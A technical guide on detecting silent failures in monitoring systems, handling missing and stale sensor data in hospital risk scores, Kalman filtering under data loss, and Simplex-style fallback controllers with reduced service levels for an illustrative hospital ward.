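A single test may pass while real events are disappearing. If the software loses 10% of events at random, a daily test has a 10% chance of failing each day. Daily testing would take ten days on average to reveal the fault, and 29 days to have a 95% chance of revealing it. With ten tests a day, the 29 days would fall to three. Repeating the same test won't help if the losses depend on the kind of event, because that test could keep passing while events of another kind are lost. The FDA's notice lists five kinds of lost event: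 pauses, ventricular tachycardia, fast rhythms that start above the ventricles, atrial fibrillation (an irregular rhythm), and the more serious degrees of AV block, a fault in the heart's electrical conduction. A sensible daily test would include at least one example of each.

FirstEnergy could have used a simple test, in which a computer changed the status of a dummy switch every five minutes and checked that an alarm appeared. The first missing alarm would have exposed the fault by about 2:20 p.m., almost an hour and a half before the flickering lights did. The same test would have shown the IT staff that the restart at 3:08 p.m. hadn't fixed the fault.

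### A watcher with its own power

A power cut that stops the gateway may also stop the device that should report the failure. That device therefore needs its own battery and its own way of alerting people. On the ward, it could be a small box at the nurses' station that buzzes when the gateway's heartbeat messages stop. For faults that need a technician, the ward can send a message every few minutes to an outside service, which phones someone when a message doesn't arrive. This service should run in a different cloud region from the model, so that one regional outage doesn't stop both.

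The box can also fail silently, so the gateway can check that it still responds, and a nurse can press its test button at the start of each shift. It is reasonable to stop adding layers of monitoring there, because a nurse who presses the button and hears no buzz knows immediately that the box has failed.

In 2003, FirstEnergy effectively had independent monitoring. Its computers were still sending accurate data to neighbouring companies and the regional coordinator, and people in several places phoned the control room with reports that contradicted its screens, but the operators trusted the screens. Control rooms and wards therefore need a rule that when an outside report conflicts with the monitor, staff treat the monitor as faulty until they have checked the equipment or the patient directly. This wastes a few minutes if the report is wrong, but ignoring a correct report can do far more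 harm.

### How often to test

A fault that gives no warning lasts until the next test. If faults happen at random moments, then on average one happens halfway through the interval between tests and goes unnoticed for half of that interval. The average share of time out of action is therefore about

U ≈ λT ÷ 2

where λ (lambda) is the number of faults per year and T is the time between tests in years. The approximation works when λT is small. For longer intervals it gives too high a figure, because it counts further faults in a system that is already dead. The chance that the system is still working at time t after a test is e^(−λt), and averaging this over the whole interval gives the exact formula:

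U = 1 − (1 − e^(−λT)) ÷ λT

With one silent fault every two years, λ is 0.5 per year. With yearly tests, λT is also 0.5, so the approximation gives 25% and the exact formula gives 21%.

| Time between tests | Share of time dead without anyone knowing | Per year |
|---|---|---|
| One year | 21% | 78 days |
| One month | 2.1% | 7.5 days |
| One week | 0.5% | 42 hours |
| One day | 0.07% | 6 hours |

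Repairs add to the time without monitoring. Without a spare on site, a ten-day repair every two years adds an average of five days a year, which is more than the total time that failures go undetected with weekly tests.

The formula also shows why the watcher itself needs testing. The invented ward has no monitoring for about 1,050 hours a year. Suppose the box at the nurses' station fails silently once every two years, and its faults are unrelated to the ward's outages. If it is tested weekly, it will be broken for about 5 of the 1,050 hours. If it is tested yearly, that rises to about 220 hours, during which the nurses may not know that the scores have stopped.

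Most automatic tests cover only some of the possible faults. Suppose a daily test finds 90% of them and the other 10% are found only in a full yearly inspection. The faults covered by the daily test cause about 5 hours of undetected failure a year, and the others cause about 215. Running the daily test every hour would cut the total by at most about 5 hours, whereas extending it to cover half of the remaining faults would cut it by over 100. Buyers tend to ask how often a system tests itself, but it is at least as important to ask which faults the test can't find.

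Testing can be too frequent if the system has to stop for it. With λ at 0.5 and a test that takes ten minutes, daily tests would stop the system for 61 hours a year, though they would eliminate most of the time that failures go undetected. The total time off is lowest when the interval between tests is √(2τ ÷ λ), where τ (tau) is the length of a test. Here that is about three days. But ten planned minutes with nurses standing by are much safer than ten minutes of unnoticed failure, so a ward might reasonably test more often.

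The formula assumes that faults occur at random and at a known rate. But many faults follow a change of software or settings, as the Philips fault may have done, so staff should run the full test after every update as well as on schedule. The fault rate is also usually unknown at first. If two years of daily tests find no fault, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as 1.5 a year (the 95% upper limit is three divided by the years of observation). Even at that rate, daily tests would keep the undetected time to about 18 hours a year.

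### How many AI failures raise no alert

*Evaluation Blindness* examined 36 publicly documented failures of AI and related systems and found that 19 of them, or 53%, raised no alert. People discovered these through audits, manual reviews or complaints. The share varied greatly with the type of failure:

| Type of failure | Cases | No alert | Median time to detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure, such as an overloaded server | 4 | 0 | 2 hours |
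| Integration, such as a model working from outdated documents | 10 | 4 | 2 days |
| Safety and compliance, such as invented legal citations | 13 | 8 | 3 days |
| Model drift, such as an unannounced change by the supplier | 4 | 2 | 5 days |
| Evaluation, such as a quality test that no longer matches real use | 5 | 5 | 30 days |

These cases can't show whether half of a hospital's own failures would be silent. They come from court documents, regulators' files, company reports, academic papers and the press, so most of them are serious. Such sources rarely mention a server that crashes, sets off an alarm and is running again in ten minutes, which makes the silent share look too high. They also can't include failures that nobody has discovered, which makes it look too low. Nobody knows which effect is larger.

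Another weakness is how the failures were labelled. Priyanka Bajaj, who wrote the study, decided which ones were silent. A second engineer independently classified 20 of the cases and agreed on the type of every one, but did not assess whether an alert had gone off. The study also counts all five evaluation failures as silent by definition. Without them, the silent share is 14 out of 31, or 45%.

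Many of the cases involve a system that gave wrong answers, such as an airline chatbot that described a refund policy that didn't exist. The four infrastructure failures are closer to a stopped monitor. None of them was silent, which is encouraging, but four is a very small sample. Even if half of all infrastructure failures were silent, a sample of four would contain no silent ones about 6% of the time. Silent failures do happen, as they did at FirstEnergy and in the control room whose analysis software kept running on old readings after a power failure.

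The study's most useful finding for a buyer may be that most of the drift, integration and evaluation failures could have been detected from signals the systems already produced, but nobody had set up a check. The same seems true of the Philips fault.

### False alarms from the detectors

Every detector adds its own alarms. Lin and Zhang list both silent failure and alert fatigue, in which people stop responding because there are too many alerts, as faults of the monitoring layer. On a ward where most alerts are already about the technology, more detectors could easily make nurses less likely to respond to the few about patients.

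False alarms are a bigger problem when real faults are rare. If the morning test with bed 21 wrongly fails one time in a hundred, it produces three or four false alarms a year. If a real fault occurs only every two years, staff would deal with about seven false alarms for each real one, and they would probably start to assume that the test was at fault. Repeating a failed test after a few minutes is an easy remedy. If the two results are independent, both will wrongly fail only about once in 27 years. But if the network is slow every morning at eight, both tests could fail for that reason, and the test should move to another time.

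Repeating a failed test can hide a partial fault. If the software loses 10% of events at random, the chance that two tests in a row fail is only 1%, so daily testing takes about 100 days on average to find the fault instead of ten. The system should record every failed first attempt, even if the repeat succeeds. Three such failures in a month would happen by chance about once in 25 years in a working system, but in roughly two months out of three with a 10% loss. A technician can check this record once a month without disturbing the nurses.

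Genuine alarms can also be too frequent to be useful. The ward's mobile link is down for 72 minutes a day. If a typical interruption lasts six minutes, that makes 12 a day, which is too many for the tablet to sound each time. The hospital already considers a score usable if its readings are less than ten minutes old, so the tablet could show a small symbol as soon as the link fails and sound only after ten minutes. If most interruptions are short and a few are long (an exponential distribution), about two a day would reach that limit. The nurse would still have a usable score by the hospital's standard until the tablet sounded, and each sound would require action.

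Braemar's heart monitor makes a similar distinction. Problems that need immediate action, such as loose electrodes, trigger an alert that the patient can silence temporarily but can't dismiss without fixing the cause. The patient can dismiss less urgent warnings, such as a low battery, but they return after a short time if the problem remains.

The alarm should reach the people who rely on the monitoring as well as those who repair it. FirstEnergy's operators lost more than half an hour because the pages about failed servers went only to the IT staff. On the ward, sending nurses every technical warning would bury the important ones, so the technician should get the error code and the name of the failed part, and the nurse should get a message such as "No scores for beds 1–20 since 14:20. Start manual rounds." The nurse's alert should go out automatically, without waiting for the technician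 to confirm the fault or find its cause.

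## Handling missing, late and stale data

A risk model takes a value for each of its inputs, so the software needs a way to handle a reading that doesn't arrive. It may fill in a typical value, such as the average for all patients or the middle of the healthy range, or it may repeat the last reading. Statisticians call both methods *imputation*. The software may instead drop the input and calculate from the others, which works only if the designers built the model to run on fewer inputs.

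On the nurse's tablet, a score based partly on filled-in values can look exactly like any other, and a heartbeat won't reveal the difference.

### A lost feed on the ward

Many hospitals use an early warning score, in which each vital sign earns more points the further it is from normal. Suppose the invented ward's model works this way and sounds an alert at 5 points. The points in this example follow the scale used by van Rossum, Alves da Silva and colleagues (2023), in *Missing data imputation techniques for wireless continuous vital signs monitoring*. One patient gets worse overnight:

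| Time | Pulse | Breaths per minute | Blood oxygen | Total points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2:00 | 96 (0 points) | 18 (1 point) | 95% (1 point) | 2 |
| 3:00 | 104 (1 point) | 20 (1 point) | 93% (2 points) | 4 |
| 4:00 | 112 (2 points) | 22 (2 points) | 91% (3 points) | 7 |

Now suppose that part of the patient's data stops arriving just after 2:00. The total on the tablet at 4:00 depends on how the software handles the gap:

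| What the software does | Only oxygen missing | All three signs missing |
|---|---|---|
| Fills in normal values | 4 | 0 |
| Repeats the last readings | 5 | 2 |
| Drops the input and scales up the rest | 6 | No score |

If the system fills in a normal oxygen value, the patient scores 4 points instead of 7 and no alert sounds. If the whole sensor fails, a patient who is becoming seriously ill gets the best possible score. Filling in the ward's average would have nearly the same effect, because most patients have near-normal readings.

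Repeating the last oxygen reading produces an alert, but only because the pulse and breathing rate are still arriving and have got worse. If all three signs stop, the total stays at 2 all night. Dropping the oxygen reading leaves 4 points from two signs, and the software scales this up to 6 for three signs. This assumes that the missing sign is as abnormal as the other two, so it would fail for a patient whose oxygen falls first. With no readings, this method can't produce a score, which is the safest result in the table because the nurse knows to check the patient.

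Oxygen is also the reading most likely to be missing. In the recordings that van Rossum and colleagues used, it was available for a median of 46% of the time, compared with 86% for pulse. Jonkers and colleagues found almost the same share for oxygen with a different sensor.

### Evidence from hospital records

To measure the effect of filling gaps, van Rossum and colleagues took complete stretches of recordings from 52 surgical patients in a Dutch hospital and deleted 5 to 60 minutes at a time. They filled the resulting 313,740 gaps by five methods and compared the results with the real readings. The points for a vital sign changed in up to 8% of the simulations, about as often upwards as downwards.

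The most accurate method drew a straight line from the last reading before the gap to the first one after it. A live monitor can't do this because the later reading doesn't exist yet. It can instead fill the gap with the last reading or the previous hour's average. When the researchers calculated two-hour averages, using the previous hour's average gave larger errors than ignoring the gap, whatever its length. Repeating the last reading gave larger errors than ignoring the gap for the longest gaps.

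The 8% figure probably understates the risk for a live score. The researchers scored the two-hour averages, and even the longest gap removed only half of the readings. They also placed the gaps at random, although errors were larger in patients whose readings varied more. They did not test filling the gaps with normal values.

A commercial model in South Korea does use normal values. VC-MAES predicts whether a ward patient will die, have a cardiac arrest or need an unplanned move to intensive care within six hours. If a value is missing, the software repeats the last one, and if there has never been one, it fills in a normal value. Sim, Hahn and colleagues (2025), in *Preserving Informative Presence*, tested this on 6,039 hospital stays. Some of them work for the company behind the model. They measured how often the model gave a higher score to a patient who deteriorated than to one who did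 not:

| How the software filled the gaps | Correct ranking |
|---|---|
| Normal values | 92% |
| Random values close to the average | 88% |
| Estimates from the patient's other data | 83% |

This result is weaker evidence for filling with normal values than it looks, because most of the gaps were blood tests that doctors had not ordered. The researchers attribute this to doctors skipping tests when a patient seems well. A test for lactate, which rises in severe illness, was missing for 83% of the stays without a serious event and only 7% of those with one. A missing test was a sign that the patient was probably fine, so filling the gap with a normal value preserved that information.

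When a sensor falls off, the missing readings are no sign that the patient is well. Gaps in vital signs may even be more common in sicker patients. Clifton, Clifton and colleagues (2015), in *‘Errors’ and omissions in paper-based early warning scores*, examined 16,795 sets of observations that nurses had recorded on paper for 200 surgical patients. A reading that should have led to an alert appeared in 15.1% of the incomplete sets and 7.6% of the complete ones. Van Rossum and colleagues suggest that sweating from fever and restlessness from delirium can both disturb a wearable sensor.

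The software should therefore record why a value is missing. Filling in a normal value may be justified if the reason is "not ordered", but not if it is "sensor lost". The example from the ward shows that filling a lost feed with normal values can hide a deteriorating patient, but none of these three studies measured how often this happens.

The Korean study also shows how a permanent gap in the data can go unnoticed. The hospital assessed patients' consciousness only in intensive care, so the researchers entered every ward patient as fully alert. If a ward patient became confused, the confusion would have added no points to their score.

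### Loud and silent errors

*Loud or Silent?* (Bui, Jaiswal and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to sort the errors that a missing input causes. Its example is a model that uses an ultrasound scan and an ECG (a recording of the heart's electrical activity) to estimate the percentage of blood the heart's main pumping chamber pushes out with each beat. Patients with an estimate of 40% or less should be referred for heart failure.

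They look at patients whom the model classified correctly with both inputs but wrongly with one missing. The error is *loud* if the estimate is close to the 40% threshold, because staff can recheck borderline results. It is *silent* if the estimate is far from the threshold, because nothing about it looks doubtful. For example, suppose the true value is 35% and staff recheck every result within 5 points of the threshold. They will recheck an estimate of 43% made without the ultrasound, but not one of 55%.

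On real recordings, with 245 studies in the test set, losing the ultrasound nearly doubled the average error:

| Inputs available | Average error, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Ultrasound and ECG | 10.3 |
| Ultrasound only | 15.1 |
| ECG only | 18.6 |

The researchers switched off one input in the finished model instead of training a new model without it. The test is realistic because a hospital whose ultrasound feed fails has to use the model it already has, but the figures come from a single run.

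So far they have measured the share of errors that are silent only on synthetic data, which they generated with known relationships between the inputs and the answer. About 31% of the errors were silent when the ultrasound was missing and 32% when the ECG was. A hospital can't assume that a third of its own errors would be silent, because real patients may differ from the synthetic data. The synthetic data show that an input's importance is a poor guide to how noticeable its loss will be. The ultrasound contributed more to accuracy than the ECG in all 12 repetitions, yet the silent shares were about equal.

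The same distinction applies to the points on the invented ward. A patient with 4 points is just below the alert threshold of 5, and a nurse might check on them anyway. If the whole sensor failed and the software filled in normal values, the tablet would show 0 points and the patient would look healthy.

When an input is missing altogether, the software can detect this and label the result, for example as "ECG only" when there is no ultrasound. This is simpler than looking for borderline results, and it also warns staff about possible errors in results that aren't borderline. Checking how close results are to the threshold is more useful when an input is present but wrong, or when so many results lack an input that staff can't recheck them all.

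### How many readings an estimate needs

Software can predict how a value has changed since the last reading instead of repeating that reading. The standard tool for this in navigation and control is the *Kalman filter*, which keeps an estimate of a changing value and a measure of how uncertain that estimate is. When a reading arrives, the filter moves its estimate towards the reading, and it moves further if the estimate was more uncertain. When a reading is missing, the filter uses its own prediction and increases the uncertainty.

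*Kalman Filtering with Intermittent Observations* (Sinopoli, Schenato and colleagues, 2004) analyses how many readings a Kalman filter can lose before its estimate becomes useless. In a chemical reactor that heats itself, for example, any departure from the planned temperature might grow by 20% a minute if nothing corrects it. If software's estimate of the temperature is wrong by 1 degree, it will be wrong by 1.2 degrees after a minute without a reading. The growth factor, *a*, is therefore 1.2.

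The calculation is simplest when readings are perfect. Let r be the share of readings that arrive, with each one lost or delivered independently, and let M be the average squared error of the prediction just before a reading is due. Small random disturbances add 1 to the squared error every minute.

1. If the reading arrives, it removes the error, and the next minute's disturbance brings the squared error to 1.
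2. If the reading is lost, the error grows by a factor of a. The squared error therefore grows by a factor of a², and the disturbance adds 1.
3. A reading is lost with probability 1 − r, so the average squared error a minute later is (1 − r)a²M + 1.
4. If (1 − r)a² is less than 1, only part of the old error carries over each minute, and the average settles at 1 ÷ (1 − (1 − r)a²). If it is 1 or more, the average keeps growing.

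The average therefore stays bounded only if

r > 1 − 1/a².

For a = 1.2, this is 1 − 1/1.44 = 0.306, so more than about 31% of readings must arrive. Real readings also contain errors, which raise the average but don't change the threshold.

| Share of readings that arrive | Average squared error when a = 1.2 |
|---|---|
| 100% | 1.0 |
| 95% | 1.1 |
| 70% | 1.8 |
| 50% | 3.6 |
| 40% | 7.4 |
| 32% | 48 |
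| 30% | Grows without limit |

Designers should stay well above the threshold, because a bounded error can still be far too large, as it is at 32%. Sinopoli and colleagues simulated a system with a growth factor of 1.25 and a threshold of 36%. They report that raising the share of readings from 30% to 40% reduced the error about a thousandfold.

The threshold also depends on how the error is measured. Squaring gives extra weight to large errors, which makes sense when a large error could cause an explosion. *Geometric remarks on Kalman filtering with intermittent observations* (2009) gives a lower threshold for the average size of the error without squaring: 1 − 1/a, or 17% in this example. *Kalman Filtering with Intermittent Observations* (Kar, Sinopoli and Moura, 2009) showed that below the threshold for squared error, the uncertainty still settles into a stable pattern as long as some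 readings arrive, but the pattern has no finite average. The estimate can therefore be reasonable most of the time and very wrong on rare occasions.

Sinopoli and colleagues proved the exact threshold for systems with a single changing quantity, but for systems with several, they could generally give only a range. *Towards Finding the Critical Value for Kalman Filtering with Intermittent Observations* (2010) later calculated the threshold for a much wider class of systems.

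The theory is most useful for machines that become unstable without correction, and for showing why the pattern of losses matters. The 31% figure can't be taken as the share of readings a hospital ward needs. If departures from normal shrink by themselves, as they do for the temperature of an unheated room, a is less than 1 and there is no threshold. Blood oxygen can't fall below zero, so its error can't grow forever.

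### Why long outages are worse than scattered losses

The 31% threshold is for independent losses, where losing one reading doesn't change the chance of losing the next. Sinopoli and colleagues expected losses in real sensor networks to be related, and a broken connection usually loses many readings in a row.

Huang and Dey (2007), in *Stability of Kalman filtering with Markovian packet losses*, studied this case. In their model, a failed connection has the same chance q of recovering at each step, so an outage lasts 1/q steps on average. The chance that it lasts more than k steps is (1 − q)^k. Over k steps without readings, the squared error grows by a factor of a^(2k). Multiplying the two gives

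(a²(1 − q))^k.

If a²(1 − q) is less than 1, long outages are rare enough that their effect on the average fades as k increases. If it is more than 1, the error grows faster than the outages become rarer.

Suppose the reactor's outages last 10 minutes on average, so q = 0.1. Then a²(1 − q) = 1.44 × 0.9 = 1.30, and the condition fails. The table shows why:

| Length of outage | Chance that an outage lasts longer | Growth in squared error | Chance × growth |
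|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 35% | 38 times | 13 |
| 20 minutes | 12% | 1,470 times | 179 |
| 40 minutes | 1.5% | 2.2 million times | 32,000 |

The condition does not depend on how often outages happen. If the connection works for 190 minutes on average between 10-minute outages, 95% of the readings arrive, about three times the 31% threshold, yet the average squared error still grows without limit. If the same 5% of losses were scattered at random, the average squared error would be 1.1. Rarer outages would delay the first disastrous error, but the average would still grow without limit.

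Huang and Dey proved that a²(1 − q) < 1 is the exact condition for the error at the end of each outage, which they call the peak. The reactor clearly fails this condition. They also proved that the condition is sufficient for the average over all times if losses are independent, or if a working connection is as likely to fail as a failed one is to recover. The reactor fits neither case, since each minute its connection has about a 0.5% chance of failing if it is working and a 10% chance of recovering if it is down.

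However, a similar sum shows that the reactor's squared error, averaged over all times, also grows without limit. At any late moment, the chance that an outage began exactly k minutes ago and is still going on is about 0.005 × 0.9^(k−1), and the squared error has grown by a factor of at least 1.44^k since it began. The product of this chance and this factor again increases with k, so the sum has no upper limit.

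Turning the condition around shows how unstable a system can be for a given average outage:

| Average outage | Fastest growth in error that meets the condition |
|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 41% a minute |
| 6 minutes | 9.5% a minute |
| 10 minutes | 5.4% a minute |
| 60 minutes | 0.8% a minute |

These limits assume one reading a minute and the same chance of recovery throughout an outage. They are too generous where recovery becomes less likely the longer an outage lasts, as with the power cuts at the Congolese health facilities.

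For an unstable system, shortening the longest outages can therefore be worth more than reducing the total time lost. The software also needs a time limit for relying on its predictions. Suppose the error in the reactor's estimate starts at 1 degree and must stay within 3 degrees. Growth of 20% a minute would by itself take six minutes to reach that limit, but with the random disturbances included, the typical error passes it during the fourth minute. By then the reactor must be in its safe state or under a simpler method of control.

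### Timestamps and age limits

The software needs the time the sensor took a reading to calculate the reading's age. Many systems record only the time of arrival, so a 3:00 reading that arrives at 3:40 looks new. The original time should stay with the value until it reaches the tablet. Otherwise, each program along the route may repeat an old value and stamp it with the current time. The software should also reject readings dated in the future, which usually mean that a clock is wrong.

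For immediate control, Sinopoli and colleagues treat a long-delayed reading as lost because it arrives too late to use. On a ward, a late reading can still matter. If the tablet receives a blood oxygen reading of 84% that is 40 minutes old, it should alert the nurse that the patient's oxygen was dangerously low at 3:00 and that the patient needs checking now, without showing 84% as the current value.

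Inputs that update at different rates can also mislead a model. Cruzes (2026), in *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty*, gives the example of a data centre whose power meters report every 30 seconds, while grid carbon emissions data arrives every five minutes and water readings every hour. If software combines the latest value from each source, it may match a power surge at 14:03 with grid data from 13:58. Attaching a timestamp to every value lets the software compare readings from the same moment, or detect when there are no matching readings.

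The age limit for each input should depend on how fast the value can change and how close it is to a dangerous level. As with holding a pump's last setting, the limit is the safety margin divided by the fastest likely rate of change. Suppose the ward considers 91% oxygen saturation dangerous and expects a deteriorating patient to lose at most half a percentage point a minute. A reading of 96% can then be used for 10 minutes, but a reading of 93% for only 4. A single limit for all patients would be too long for those closest to danger. Even the shorter limit can't protect a patient with a blocked airway, whose oxygen may fall much faster.

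Van Rossum and colleagues suggest also varying the limit by patient. Filling gaps of up to an hour could be acceptable for a patient who has been stable for two days and is about to go home, but they would fill only short gaps for someone who has just left intensive care.

An age limit also has to allow for how often new data arrive. Cruzes proposes a limit of five minutes for grid emissions data because the grid can change that quickly, but the services that supply these data update only about every five minutes. Any delay in delivery would make one reading expire before the next arrived, and the system would keep stopping and starting. The operator then needs faster data or a larger safety margin, because relaxing the limit would only hide the problem.

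A reading can have a correct, recent timestamp and still be stale if the sensor has frozen and keeps sending the same number. A real pulse varies from minute to minute. If a pulse reading matches the previous one 10% of the time, ten identical readings in a row would happen by chance about once in a billion sequences, so the software can safely flag them. This check works less well for blood oxygen, which often stays at 97% for long periods in a healthy patient.

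### Substitutes, ranges and refusing to answer

Cruzes proposes a three-tier policy for inputs that are missing or too old in data centres that run AI. Because it is a design proposal, a buyer should treat it as a checklist and not as tested practice. The last column applies the policy to the invented ward.

| Response | Suitable for | Data-centre example | Ward example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use a forecast or the latest reading, with wider uncertainty | Values that change slowly | Water use | A stable patient's pulse from four minutes ago |
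| Assume a cautious limit | Safety-critical values with a safe direction in which to be wrong | The lowest likely amount of spare power | The lowest likely charge in the gateway's battery |
| Hold the decision until fresh data arrive | Values with no safe substitute | Whether a network link has a fault | Blood oxygen past its age limit |

The second tier needs care because assuming the worst can cause too many alerts. Underestimating battery charge only makes staff act early. But on a ward using the sensor that Jonkers and colleagues tested, assuming the worst about every missing oxygen reading would give about ten patients at a time 3 extra points, and nurses would soon ignore the alerts.

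Under the same proposal, each value carries a flag showing whether it is a recent measurement, an estimate or a cautious substitute. The control software has to read these flags and limit its actions accordingly. If a flag appeared only in a technician's log, the model would go on using the estimate as if it were a measurement.

On the ward, the software could show the wider uncertainty as a range of scores. At 4:00, the deteriorating patient has 4 points from pulse and breathing, and the missing oxygen reading could add 0 to 3 more. The tablet would show "4–7, oxygen missing" and prompt the nurse to measure oxygen, because the range includes the alert threshold of 5. The range at 3:00 was already 2–5, so this rule would have sent a nurse to the bed an hour earlier. At 2:00 it was 1–4, so the total score alone would not have required a check. But many hospitals also respond to a single very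 abnormal sign, and those hospitals would need to check oxygen even then.

Ranges are harder to produce for a complex AI model, because its score may not rise or fall steadily with each input. One approach is to run the model several times with different plausible values for the missing reading and show the lowest and highest scores. If the alert threshold falls between them, the missing reading could change the decision and someone should measure it.

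When data are missing, a system should sometimes give no score. *A validated, real-time prediction model for favorable outcomes in hospitalized COVID-19 patients* describes a hospital system that shows "Missing Data" when it lacks a value it needs. But when the researchers tested the model on past records, they filled most gaps with earlier values or zeros, so their results could include predictions for patients who would have had no score in live use. A buyer should ask for accuracy figures from tests that handle missing data as the live system does, and for the share of patients who get no score.

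Refusing to answer has drawbacks, as the Thai eye clinics found. On the ward, each refusal means a manual check, so a limit that is too strict could take up more nursing time than the system saves. Most gaps in the recordings that van Rossum and colleagues studied lasted 1 to 5 minutes, although the longer gaps made up more of the total missing time. A ten-minute limit would therefore avoid most interruptions to the nurses' work and still identify the longer, more dangerous gaps.

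When the system refuses to give a score, the tablet should remove the old one, because a tired nurse may read even a greyed-out score as current. The tablet can instead show the last measured values with their times, such as "oxygen 95% at 2:00", so the nurse can compare them with a new measurement.

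## Building reduced levels of service and switching between them

When the cloud model fails, a smaller on-site model or a simple points score can take over, so a hospital ward doesn't have to go straight back to paper charts. But each extra level of service needs a switch, which can act too late, act too often or break.

### A simple controller behind a capable one

The best-known design for such a switch is the *Simplex architecture*, which the computer scientist Lui Sha described in a 2001 paper, *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. It combines a capable controller that nobody has proved safe, a simple controller that engineers have proved safe, and a switch. The capable controller runs the machine until one of its commands might put the machine in a state from which the simple controller could not recover it. The switch then gives control to the simple controller. Crenshaw (2008),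 whose dissertation committee Sha chaired, describes this as keeping the safety of the simple controller while gaining the features of the capable one.

Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains the idea using the example of sorting a list. Programmers have a fast sorting program that they can't verify and a slow one that they can. They run the fast one with a time limit and prevent it from adding, deleting or changing items. A short program then checks that the result is in order, which is much easier than sorting. If the result is wrong or late, the slow program sorts the list instead, so the final list is always correct even when the fast program fails.

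Commands to a moving machine are harder to check, because there may be no way to tell whether a command is right. The switch can instead check whether the simple controller could still stabilise the machine after the command. In Sha's example, the Boeing 777 has complex normal flight software and a backup that uses control rules from the older 747. The normal software should keep the aircraft within the conditions the backup can handle.

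The capable controller can also be a person. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a student pilot who passed out in a tight turn in an F-16 in 2016. The jet dived from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An automatic system then levelled the wings and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

### One switch, step by step

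*A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) defines a state as recoverable if the simple controller can keep the machine safe from that point on. A machine that has not yet crashed may already be in an unrecoverable state. In an example from Hobbs and colleagues, a car moving at 100 miles an hour is two feet from a wall, and no brakes can stop it in time.

Suppose an AI drives a warehouse robot towards a wall at its top speed of 2 metres a second. The simple controller only brakes. The brakes take 0.2 seconds to respond, while the robot travels 0.4 metres, and then need another 2 metres to stop it. The robot is therefore recoverable as long as it is at least 2.4 metres from the wall. The switch runs every 0.1 seconds:

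1. The robot is 2.75 metres from the wall, and the AI's next command is to continue at full speed.
2. The switch calculates that this would bring the robot to 2.55 metres by the next check. The brakes could still stop it from there, so the switch allows the command.
3. At 2.55 metres, the AI again commands full speed. This would bring the robot to 2.35 metres, which is too close, so the switch rejects the command and applies the brakes.
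4. The robot stops 15 centimetres from the wall.

If the switch misses a single check, it starts braking the robot 2.35 metres from the wall, and the robot hits the wall at about 0.3 metres a second. If braking starts only 1 metre from the wall, the robot hits it at 1.7 metres a second.

These calculations are reliable only if they describe the machine accurately. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, tested a robot that had to stay within 1 metre of its path. Its switch ran every 0.05 seconds. In an idealised simulation, looking one check ahead was enough to keep the robot within that limit in all 4,000 runs, even though the researchers reversed the steering for three seconds in each. When they used the same rule on the real robot, deliberate faults carried it up to 11.44 metres off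 the path. The researchers attribute this to physical effects that their equations left out, such as wheel slip and slow motors.

Looking fifteen checks (0.75 seconds) ahead kept the real robot within 0.69 metres in every test. Ten checks were nearly enough, but the robot crossed the limit three times when it could switch between two simple controllers during a recovery. Designers therefore have to measure the safety margin on the real machine.

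A larger margin makes the simple controller take over sooner, which wastes some of the capable controller's ability, though it wasted little in this case. The researchers also tested a neural network that imitated a human driver. It steered the robot around an urban track, with the switch looking twelve checks ahead. Apart from the start and end of the route, the simple controllers took over about once per run, for roughly a second.

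### If the switch itself fails

The original Simplex design protects only against faults in the capable controller. Abdi, Mancuso and colleagues point out in *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) that a fault in the operating system can crash the simple controller or the switch, leaving the machine unsafe.

Their remedy is to run the simple controller first in each cycle, so that it puts a safe command in the output. The capable controller then calculates its own command. The switch runs last and replaces the safe command only if the new one passes the check. If the capable controller or the switch crashes, the safe command is already in place. If the simple controller doesn't finish on time, a watchdog timer restarts the whole computer.

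This works only if the computer restarts before the machine needs its next command. It also assumes that faults don't alter the sensor readings. If the robot's distance sensor froze at 5 metres, the two controllers and the switch would all rely on a false reading.

The invented ward can use the same order. The gateway can show a simple points score as soon as the readings arrive, then replace it with the AI's score when that is ready. If the AI or the switching software crashes, the nurse still has the points score. If the whole gateway stops, the tablet shows the nurse an instruction to start manual rounds.

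### Four levels for the ward

The ward could have these four levels. The times assume that the gateway, with its battery, works 99.9% of the time, that the local computer works 99% of the time, and that parts fail independently.

| Level | Time per day | What the ward loses | Message on the tablet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud model | 22 hours 40 minutes | Nothing | None |
| Small model on a local computer | 78 minutes | Accuracy: it detects 80% of patients who are getting worse, instead of 90% | "Backup model since 14:20. It misses more patients. Keep to normal rounds." |
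| Fixed early-warning score on the gateway | Under 1 minute | Any use of trends, age or medical history | "Points score only since 14:20. Check anyone who worries you, whatever the score." |
| Paper rounds | 1 to 2 minutes | All monitoring between rounds | "No scores for beds 1–20 since 14:20. Start manual rounds." |

The message should stay on the screen for as long as the reduced level of service lasts, because a nurse who starts work at 15:00 will not have seen a pop-up that appeared at 14:20.

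With a battery but no local model, the ward would detect about 82% of the patients who get worse, after allowing for gaps in the sensor data. Adding the local model would raise this to about 86%. The gain would be larger if the mobile link tends to fail during storms.

The fixed points score is worth having because it needs only a few lines of code and a faulty software update could disable both models at once. The estimate that the ward would rely on it for about five hours a year assumes that the models fail independently. The score protects against a shared failure only if it doesn't use the models' software or sign-in service.

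A fixed score can also help while the cloud model is working. The hospital could let the model add alerts but never cancel one from the fixed score, so that a patient with 5 points always triggers an alert. Like the slow sorting program, this guarantees a minimum standard. But it also produces more false alerts, because the model can no longer suppress those from the fixed score.

A failure can make the ward skip levels, as when a failed gateway takes it straight from the cloud model to paper. If one nurse doing rounds needs four minutes per patient, checking 20 patients takes 80 minutes, so the tablet should list the beds in order of last known risk, even though it has removed the old scores.

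### How much a smaller model loses

The best measurements of backup models come from small servers that run image-recognition software near its users. These servers rarely have room for a full-size backup of every model. *FailLite* (Wu, Hanafy and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that uses smaller versions as backups. One model in the paper's comparison was about a fifth the size of the largest of its type, but only 1.9% less accurate.

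FailLite keeps the backups of critical applications in memory and the others on disk. Loading a model from disk takes 594 milliseconds if it is 158 megabytes and 2,294 milliseconds if it is 806 megabytes. The system therefore loads the smallest version first to restore the service, then replaces it with a larger one.

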